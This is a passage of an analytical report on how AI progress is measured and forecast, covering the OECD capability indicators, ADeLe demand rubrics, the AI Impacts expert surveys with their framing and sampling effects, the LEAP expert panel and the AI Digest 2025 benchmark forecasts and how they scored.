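The OECD planned to work out an updating method in 2025 and carry out the first update at the start of 2026. The next edition was to cover "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The OECD also planned to launch a monthly expert survey in 2026, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, to ask about aspects of AI that public benchmarks do not test.

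In early 2026 the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version. Its two priorities for the year were keeping the indicators up to date and linking the scales to jobs, and it mentioned neither new ratings nor a survey. The OECD (2026) has published a measure of how close AI comes to the abilities that each occupation requires, but its abstract refers to "current AI capabilities" without a date. As of October 2026, it is unclear whether the updating protocol or the survey exists. The only confirmed ratings are those of November 2024, and a single round cannot show a trend.

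Those ratings are now almost two years old, and the one for problem solving is probably the most out of date. The experts had seen a preview of o1, an early reasoning model, and thought it was still too brittle for level 3. Newer models that reason at length have since done very well on Sapenov and Savelka's PISA mathematics questions. Those questions test one part of level 3, but not the social and ethical reasoning in the same description.

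### Rating the question instead of the machine

One of the nine scales, Metacognition, already works differently. José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen defined its levels by how demanding a task is, without reference to the performance of AI or people. At level 3, for example, a robot comes to a door with an unfamiliar handle and has to look up how the handle works or experiment. To try out the scale, they estimated the demand level of every question in three benchmarks, one of which tests whether a system can tell which information it needs to answer a question. They then compared the results of LLMs with these levels.

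Hernández-Orallo and colleagues extended the approach in 2025 to a larger set of rubrics called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Each rubric describes what makes a question more demanding in one respect, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. Once raters have applied the rubrics to a benchmark's questions, a system's successes and failures show what level of demand it can handle.

| Demand level of the questions | Solved in the first year | Solved in the second year |
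|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97% |
| 2 | 85% | 90% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% |
| 4 | 35% | 45% |
| 5 | 10% | 15% |

If a level counts only when the system solves at least 80% of the questions at that level, the system is at level 2 in both years. If its ability is instead the point on the scale where it would solve half the questions, drawing a straight line between neighbouring levels gives 3.4 in the first year and 3.8 in the second, so the progress is visible. The organisers can also replace questions that have become too easy, because the rubric places the new ones on the same scale.

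Another approach is to infer capabilities from how scores on different benchmarks correlate, but the results conflict. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three underlying capabilities in language models and another that found only one. Rubrics avoid this conflict by fixing the dimensions in advance, though the people who write the rubrics then have to choose those dimensions.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses ADeLe scores for 21 LLMs and finds steady progress on every observable dimension. Where a comparison was possible, the models overtook good students aged 13 to 14 (roughly the top fifth) in 2023 and 2024. Almost all the trends were linear, with no sign of a sudden change of pace.

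A straight line means little, however, unless the steps between levels are equally large. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises this objection to benchmark scores. They can rank systems, but a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. The same objection applies to the OECD's levels. Romero and colleagues' formula would give the steps a fixed meaning, but only to the extent that its estimates for the world's population are reliable.

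Rubrics also shift the judgement to rating the demands of each question. A new rater who finds the same questions easier would lower the measured ability of every system. The organisers can detect this by having the new rater rate some of the old questions too. Rubrics still require test questions, though, and for manipulation at levels 4 and 5 the OECD's author found hardly any tests to which raters could apply a rubric.

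## The AI Impacts surveys: nearly the same questions put to changing samples

The research organisation AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking when machines will match people at every kind of work. It keeps almost all its questions but invites recently published AI researchers each time, so most respondents are probably new. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, so one person's change of mind has no visible effect on the results, unlike in the OECD's small panels.

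The survey's two main questions are about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents are told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt.

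### Who answered in each round

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first round. The team invited researchers who had published papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in the year before the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the next two rounds.

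| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors invited | NeurIPS and ICML | A random half of NeurIPS and ICML | Six venues |
| Invitations | 1,634 | about 4,300 | 20,066 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The number of invitations for 2022 is calculated by dividing the number of respondents by the response rate. The response rate for 2023 is based only on the 18,459 e-mail addresses that worked. The four venues added that year were the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR.

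The organisers offered a reward in 2016. Before offering one in 2023, they tested whether paying people was worthwhile. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two random groups of 1,003 researchers, one promised $50 and the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone.

The combined forecasts put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2061 in the first round, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results of the 2024 round as coming soon. The report followed in September 2026, more than a year and a half after the answers were collected. Press coverage of it gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL.

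Some sources give 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round because AI Impacts originally published 2059. A footnote in the preprint of the journal article, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), explains that small changes to the code and better data cleaning, applied to the same answers, moved the result by a year. That difference is as large as the whole reported movement between 2016 and 2022, so those two rounds show no change in the date.

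The reported FAOL date from the 2016 survey also varies. The first paper gives 122 years in its text, which makes 2138, but rounds this to 120 in its abstract. The journal article gives 2138 in a table and 2136 in the text.

### Two ways of asking for the same date

AI Impacts asks each timing question in two forms and randomly assigns respondents to one of them. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the number of years until they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled view should give equivalent answers to both.

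The fixed-years framing produces later dates than the fixed-probabilities framing in every round. In 2023, an even chance of HLMI was 34 years away under the first framing and 17 years away under the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they weight both equally, which puts the combined date 24 years away.

This wording effect is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. If AI Impacts had used only the fixed-probabilities framing in 2023, the date would have fallen from 2060 to 2040, but with only the fixed-years framing it would have fallen to 2057. The published trend avoids this problem because about half the respondents get each framing in every round. Even the fixed-years framing gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

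The fixed-years question uses 10, 20 and 50 years for tasks and occupations, but 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI. Grace and colleagues write that the discrepancy began by accident in an earlier round and that they kept it for consistency. The first paper lists the years as 10, 25 and 50, which matches neither version. Keeping the mistake was sensible, since correcting it would have changed the question that produces the headline date, and asking about 40 years does no obvious harm.

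### Turning three answers into a curve

Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. To get a probability for every year, the organisers fit a gamma curve to the three points. The curve depends on two numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*:

*probability by year t = area under s^(k−1) × e^(−s/θ) from 0 to t, divided by the area from 0 to infinity*

The curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. A computer finds the *k* and *θ* that minimize the total squared distance between the curve and the three answers.

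Suppose a respondent in 2023 gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 60% within 40. The best-fitting gamma curve, with a shape of about 1.8 and a scale of about 23, gives 11%, 29% and 60% at those dates. It reaches 50% after about 32 years, in 2055, although the respondent never named that year.

Other curves would fit these answers as well, such as a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed. The table compares the two curves for this respondent and for a more sceptical one asked about FAOL. Both respondents are invented.

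| Answers | Even chance, gamma curve | Even chance, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 60% in 40 | 32 years | 32 years |
| 2% in 10 years, 5% in 20, 20% in 50 | about 110 years | almost 140 years |

The choice of curve doesn't affect the first respondent's date, because the 50% point lies between two of the answers. The second respondent's 50% point lies far beyond the last answer, so the date depends as much on the type of curve as on the person. Most FAOL dates are of this second kind, at least under the fixed-years framing, so a year such as 2116 is very approximate.

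The organisers then average the curves, year by year. The combined date is the year when the average probability reaches 50%, which is not the same as the average or median of the individual dates. People who expect a milestone very late or never strongly influence it. If one curve in five stays near zero, the rest must average about 62.5% before the combined forecast reaches 50%.

The gap between Müller and Bostrom's median year of 2040 and the 2061 date from Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey doesn't necessarily mean that experts had become two decades more pessimistic. Grace and colleagues started from Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI but made it more demanding. They also gave half their respondents the framing that produces later dates, and they averaged curves where Müller and Bostrom took a median. Each of these differences could have made the date later without any change of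 opinion.

### Every task and every occupation

The answers on HLMI and FAOL contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task could fill every occupation. The probability of FAOL should therefore be at least as high as that of HLMI in every year. But in the 2023 forecasts, HLMI has an even chance by 2047, while FAOL has only a 10% chance by 2037 and doesn't reach an even chance until 2116.

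AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But because it chose those people at random, the two groups should hold much the same opinions, and a difference of 69 years is far too large to be chance.

Grace and colleagues offer several explanations and settle on none. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines can take over. Thinking about specific jobs may make full automation seem more remote. From their test interviews, the researchers also suspect that some people think of physical work only when they are asked about occupations, or predict when employers will adopt the machines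 despite the instruction not to.

AI Impacts could narrow these down by giving some of the HLMI group the four occupations first. The survey's third approach suggests that FAOL is the outlier. Respondents stated what fraction of the way to human level their own area of AI had come since they entered it, and how long that had taken. At the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. However, an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

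The size of the conflict also changes from round to round.

| Round | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap in years | Wait for FAOL divided by wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap almost halved between 2022 and 2024, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of years can't correct for the wording effect. If AI Impacts had dropped the HLMI question after 2022 and estimated the next result by subtracting 104 years from the FAOL date, its 2023 estimate would have put HLMI in 2012, eleven years before the survey.

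A ratio works better for the later rounds. In 2022, the wait for FAOL was 3.7 times the wait for HLMI. Dividing the 2023 FAOL wait by 3.7 gives an HLMI date of 2048, one year off that survey's result. The 2023 ratio gives 2043 for the 2024 round, also one year off. But the 2016 ratio would have given 2074 for the 2022 round, where the result was 2060. Chance may explain part of that miss, because only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

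The two questions also give different trends. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date hardly changed, while the FAOL date moved 26 years further into the future. A commentator who followed only FAOL would have reported that AI researchers were growing more sceptical.

### Opinion or sample: the 13-year shift

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period, so a change of opinion is plausible. But AI Impacts also began recruiting from six venues instead of two, and the new venues may have attracted people who had always expected HLMI sooner.

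Grace and colleagues tested whether the added venues explained the shift by splitting the 2023 sample. About 58% of the people who opened the survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and the rest came only from the added venues. The two groups' dates for HLMI differed by a quarter of a year. Their dates for FAOL differed by 6.3 years, but the newcomers were only 42% of the sample, so adding them would have accounted for roughly two or three years of the 48-year shift. The change of venues therefore explains almost none of the shift in either date.

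A different mix of countries can't explain the shift either. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Even switching from a sample with nobody educated there to one made up entirely of such respondents would have moved the date by only about 11 years. The mix could have mattered more in 2016, when Asian respondents expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans expected it in 74.

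The rounds also differed in completion rate. In 2022, 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. If the people who left early had unusual views, the two rounds would not be comparable. But dropout appears not to have affected the main questions. In both years, 62% of all respondents gave a usable answer on HLMI, and 27% or 28% gave one on FAOL, so most of those who left in 2022 probably did so after these questions or in equal numbers from each group.

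To check whether chance could explain the shift, the organisers used Yuen's test, which compares averages after discarding the most extreme answers at both ends. Among respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing, the estimated time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. For FAOL it was 37.5 years shorter, with an interval from 13 to 62 years.

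The shift therefore mostly reflects a change of opinion among researchers who publish at these venues. AI Impacts also changed part of the question order in 2023, and the effect of that change is untested. The gap between HLMI and FAOL suggests that earlier questions may affect later answers, so the new order could have moved the forecasts by a few years.

The latest round, in 2024, gave a date of 2042, which continues the movement, but we can't tell from that date alone whether the sample resembled the one from 2023. The organisers' tests for 2023 do not apply to 2024.

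### Who is missing from the sample

Even a stable sample can be unrepresentative. The organisers used public information to compare 369 people who responded in 2023 with 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as people contacted overall.

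The shortage of industry researchers matters most because much of the leading work in AI takes place in a few companies. Grace and colleagues compare industry with academia but do not report separately on the laboratories that build the most advanced models. Staff at these laboratories may ignore the invitation, or may not receive one because they did not publish at one of the six venues in the previous year. Staff have fewer chances to qualify if their company keeps its methods secret.

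Correcting for the missing industry researchers would probably change the HLMI date very little. Suppose 20% of respondents work in industry, about the share in 2016, and industry researchers expect HLMI five years earlier than academics. If they were underrepresented as they were in 2023, their true share would be about 31%, and reweighting the answers would move the date by roughly half a year. The organisers also found that, apart from region, most characteristics of respondents had no significant link to their HLMI dates. But these results are weak evidence about the staff of a few leading laboratories, who could differ from other industry researchers because they see unreleased systems. If fewer of them took part over time, the survey would capture less of what they know, even with the same questions.

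Critics have also suspected that people worried about AI respond more often. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentions only the future of AI progress and that few respondents specialize in the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought about these effects little or very little gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as respondents overall.

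### The repeated tasks

Respondents in each round also forecast when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds share 32 tasks, with minor edits. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories would need less than a year to get AI to do it. This allowance is ambiguous in the same way as the OECD's year of preparation, but the ambiguity matters less here because it can shift a forecast date by only about a year.

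The task forecasts moved much less than the HLMI date. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for the 32 tasks came forward by one year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Only seven of these shifts were statistically significant by Yuen's test. All seven were towards earlier dates, and chance alone would produce only one or two significant shifts in either direction, so a general move towards earlier dates is likely. However, the survey can't measure the shift well for a single task.

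One of the unclear cases is the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of doing as well as the best human entrants within ten years. After trimming, their answers under the fixed-probabilities framing averaged 2.9 years earlier than in 2022, but the confidence interval runs from 10.8 years earlier to 4.9 years later. The result is unclear because each respondent rated only four tasks, which left too few answers for this one. The change in sample was not the cause, since the difference between the old and new venues was about three weeks.

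The Putnam question is easier to check than most, because the machine's marks can be compared with those of human entrants, whereas nobody can say in advance whether a song is good enough for the US Top 40. But the wording leaves open whether the machine has the same time limit as the students and how many attempts it gets. These gaps don't affect the trend in forecasts, because the wording is the same in each round, but they would matter in judging whether a forecast was right.

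Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds than in 2016 and three had earlier ones, although the HLMI date had moved earlier. The method may be part of the reason. A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so it can never place a milestone in the past. Respondents with the fixed-years framing can't either, because the first date they see is ten years away. The organisers kept all the old tasks, including any they thought AI had already achieved. If AI mastered a task in 2021, the 2022 and 2023 surveys would still give it a future date, and that date would move later with every round.

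Respondents in the first round predicted, for example, that AI would translate languages by 2024 and write high-school essays by 2026. Once AI can do a task, forecasts for that task no longer measure progress, and an average that includes them will understate how much opinion has changed. The organisers could avoid this by first asking whether AI can already do the task.

### Old and new wordings in the same round

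In 2023, AI Impacts tested a new version of its question about human extinction alongside the two old ones. Each respondent saw one of the three, chosen at random (a split sample). All three ask for the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Respondents, 2023 | Median | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
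| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | not asked | 14.4% |

The second version describes one particular way AI advances could lead to disaster, so its probability can't exceed that of the first. Yet respondents rated it higher in both rounds. In 2023 its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 5.5 points based on the published spread of the answers. Naming a specific cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

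The third version adds a time limit, which should lower the answers or leave them unchanged. Its mean was 1.8 points lower than the first version's, with an interval from 3.9 points lower to 0.3 points higher. If AI Impacts had replaced the first version with the third, readers would have seen the mean drop from 15.7% in 2022 to 14.4% in 2023 and might have concluded that researchers were a little less worried. But some people still got the first version in 2023, and their answers were slightly higher than in 2022, by an amount that could easily be chance.

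The organisers also tested two wordings of a question about whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Half the respondents saw an extra example of such research, on bias in AI models. The two groups' answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations, and the organisers combined them. With 1,329 respondents, an effect larger than about 0.14 standard deviations is unlikely, although the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that the wordings are equivalent.

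On a separate question about the overall effects of HLMI, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome, "e.g. human extinction", fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while answers to the direct extinction questions hardly changed. Respondents who quit the survey early in 2022 may explain part of the fall. Only 76% of that year's respondents answered this question, compared with 97% in 2023. If people with little concern about AI were more likely to quit, the 2022 mean was too high. The median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the fall in the mean is weak evidence of a change in opinion.

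### The 2019 survey and its returning respondents

AI Impacts draws a fresh sample for each round. It assumes that some people remember an earlier survey, but its reports do not follow individuals from one round to the next or include a comparison of returning respondents like the OECD's.

A different team made such a comparison in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). They surveyed a new sample of NeurIPS and ICML authors and recontacted people who had answered in 2016. They asked about "human-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every or almost every task people can do now. "Almost every" makes this a lower standard than AI Impacts' HLMI, so it should produce earlier dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060, nearly the same date as AI Impacts found in 2016 and 2022. Either respondents paid little attention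 to the definition, or its effect happened to offset a difference in opinion or sample.

Among the people who had answered in 2016, the date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. Zhang and colleagues found that this change was not statistically significant, probably because the group was small. It does show that results from fresh samples can stay steady while the answers of earlier respondents change, which fresh samples alone would not reveal.

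The 2019 survey also included the question about the overall effects of advanced AI. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part, and that their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in all three AI Impacts rounds from 2016 to 2023. If the four results are combined into one series, the dip in 2019 could mean that researchers became less worried after 2016 and more worried again by 2022, but it could equally come from the different definition or the different sample. Neither team asked both versions in the same year, so there is no way to tell.

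## Standing panels and forecasts of benchmark scores

AI Impacts surveys a fresh sample each time, so the trend in its dates does not show how individual researchers change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to show this. It has surveyed the panel's members about once a month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. Many of the questions are about a benchmark score or a statistic that will be published later. The institute can mark these forecasts right or wrong, provided the benchmark still exists in the same form.

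### Who sits on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", whose predictions were very accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the public.

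Each survey has five or six questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. It calculates the prizes with proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, which give people the best results on average when they state what they really believe. When the answer is a quantity, experts usually give three values. An expert who answers 60%, 75% and 85% for a benchmark score thinks the score has a one-in-four chance of being below 60%, an even chance of being below 75%, and a one-in-four chance of being above 85%.

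The institute also weights the experts' answers so that the sample matches its target group, the people it first set out to invite, in age, employer and several other characteristics. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of the first survey's respondents, and weighting raised their share to 16%. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about risks from AI, were 14% of the target group and 28% of respondents, and weighting cut their share to 12%. Murphy and colleagues found that weighting hardly changed the overall results. Weighting can't correct for differences that the institute did not measure, such as what laboratory staff know about unreleased models.

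### Dropouts

The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, and by another 4% in the third. Murphy and colleagues say they will monitor these losses and check whether they bias the results.

The published counts of experts are not quite consistent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts in the second survey. If 277 remained after a 23% fall, the first survey must have had about 360, which is more than the 339 who completed at least one of the first three surveys. At least one of these figures must have been counted differently.

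The safest way to handle dropouts is to compare only people who answered both times. The institute did this when it first repeated a question, in its eighth survey (20 April to 11 May 2026). The question asks how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Examples on the scale include credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists divide 100% probability among levels 5 to 10, and the institute calculates each person's average level.

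| Group, returning members only | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) bases the first two rows on 264 people, at least two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters in the first survey. That is a good retention rate after nine months. As with the OECD's returning experts, newcomers can't have caused the rise, but those who left might have changed their views differently from those who stayed. If a third of the experts had left, and their average would have fallen by 0.4, the full group's average would not have changed.

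The rise is also less widespread than it looks from the averages. Among returning participants, 15% moved up by more than one level, 11% moved down by more than one level, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. The institute considers the question inherently subjective and does not intend to resolve it, so the comparison can show that opinions changed, but nobody will be able to score the answers for accuracy.

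### AGI by majority vote

The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's post has "update" in its title but reports no earlier answers to this question, so the AGI dates can't show a trend yet.

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, "more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree" that AGI exists, and the year in which they would expect this to happen. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms "the 90th percentile professional human employee" of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A footnote in the post gives a different definition with a higher standard, under which the system must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The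 main text presents the first definition as the one in the question.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 does not account for the 20% chance that the vote never passes. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. A straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 gives 2057 or 2058 for that point. This is approximate, because each figure is a median across different people. AI Impacts' dates for HLMI already allow for the chance that it never arrives, so 2050 is not comparable with them.

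The result also depends on who is on the panel when it votes. Suppose 45 of 100 panelists agree that AGI exists and 55 disagree. If 11 sceptics leave, 45 of the remaining 89 agree, which is a majority, although nobody has changed their mind and AI has not improved. A fair rule would fix the make-up of the voting panel and include a procedure for replacing people who leave. It would also set how often the institute must hold the vote, because the recorded year can't be earlier than the first vote that passes.

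### When 23% of panelists became a 23% chance

An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute because the institute reported a forecast of how panelists would vote as if it were the probability of an outcome. The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would, at that point, choose each description as the best match. For rapid progress, in which AI can surpass the best human minds and workers, experts' answers averaged 23%. Murphy and colleagues wrote in the original version of their paper that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world closest to that scenario.

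Critics objected that the experts had predicted a share of votes, which can differ greatly from a probability. Let *P* be the probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share who would choose it anyway if it did not:

*expected share of votes = P × a + (1 − P) × b*

| Probability of rapid progress (*P*) | Votes for "rapid" if it happens (*a*) | Votes for "rapid" if it does not (*b*) | Expected share of votes |
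|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

The original wording is correct only in special cases, such as the middle row, where everyone later agrees about what happened. Even this formula assumes that experts averaged over possible futures. Someone who is 51% sure of overwhelming progress, and otherwise expects none, could answer 51%, which is the average, or 100%, which is the vote they think most likely.

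By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A co-author had defended the use of probabilities, arguing that a crowd's later judgement can stand in for a fact that is hard to establish. That is a reasonable way to resolve a vague question, but the institute would still have to ask for a probability, as it does in the AGI question.

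The critics also pointed out that panelists had no option below "slow". In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can make coffee in some homes. Someone who expected much less progress would still have had to choose it. Murphy and colleagues had wrongly described the 28% average for this scenario as the chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels".

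The experts in the paper also don't match the panel described in the question, which was 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry staff and 35% policy specialists. Of the paper's 339 experts, 22% were computer scientists and 20% were economists. The institute promised to recruit a panel with the stated mix if membership changed significantly. It should use that mix in 2030, because the experts were forecasting how that panel would vote.

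Good Judgment, the company through which the institute recruited its superforecasters, makes a separate complaint in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It argues that the institute's summary of a survey on when AI will outdo superforecasters lacks the nuance of the full report. The company has a commercial interest in the survey's question.

### The yearly surveys and how the 2025 forecasts scored

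The website AI Digest runs a yearly survey with much shorter deadlines. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast what five benchmark scores, among other things, would be at the end of 2025. The organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, so the respondents don't represent AI researchers as a whole. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published the results. The last column of the table is calculated from these results.

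| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Forecast rise as a share of the actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
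| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

The forecasters predicted scores on RE-Bench and FrontierMath well but badly underestimated scores on Cybench. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills.

The first column of scores overstates the skill of forecasters who answered late, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. It ranks the two groups separately, but the published medians combine them. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 16 points above o3's score, while the actual result was nine points above it.

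Some of the results changed or were incomplete. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result was 66.3%, six points above the forecast. An update then raised the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and the highest possible score differs from task to task. The maximum average is 1.82 across all seven tasks, but it could be from 1.54 to 2.03 across five, depending on which two are missing.

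SWE-bench Verified may have had a lower ceiling than the forecasters knew. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 84%, below the median forecast of 88%. The real ceiling is less clear, because Epoch found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, and OpenAI found that models had seen some of them in training. The seven-point overestimate is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters expected too much of AI.

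Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in four areas. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The median forecast for the fourth area, persuasion, was 40%, but OpenAI removed that category and the organisers left the question unresolved. Counting the removal as "not raised" would have improved the overall score to 0.233, so with this few questions, the treatment of one removed category determines whether the group did better than answering 50% each time.

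Outside the benchmarks, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave forecasters a starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch later put the end-of-2024 value at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, so a current figure would have brought their forecasts closer to the result, though still well below it. LEAP had a similar problem with its baseline. Panelists saw that generative AI assisted 2% of US working hours, and the experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18%. Researchers then revised the source, and Murphy and colleagues now use a baseline of 4.1%. The experts forecast a ninefold increase from the number they saw, but the report presents it as just over fourfold.

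Half the forecasters in the 2025 survey expected HLMI by 2030. The AI Futures Project suggests that, naively, AI is on track for that date because these forecasters' benchmark predictions were about right. But forecasters with later dates did about equally well on the survey, so the scores are not evidence for either view. Epoch's account of the survey uses AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, which apparently includes physical work, while the AI Futures Project's account mentions only cognitive tasks.

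The 2026 survey closed on 25 January. Its announcement lists benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI improves what people can do. Uplift had no heading of its own in 2025, and the list no longer mentions OpenAI's risk ratings. The organisers could not have kept the persuasion question unchanged, because the category no longer existed. The five benchmarks were also not equally worth repeating. After 2025, FrontierMath scores could still rise by 59 points, but SWE-bench Verified and Cybench scores could rise by less than 20. Keeping nearly solved benchmarks will make progress look slower every year, but replacing them prevents comparison with earlier surveys.

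### Three benchmarks that changed after people made forecasts

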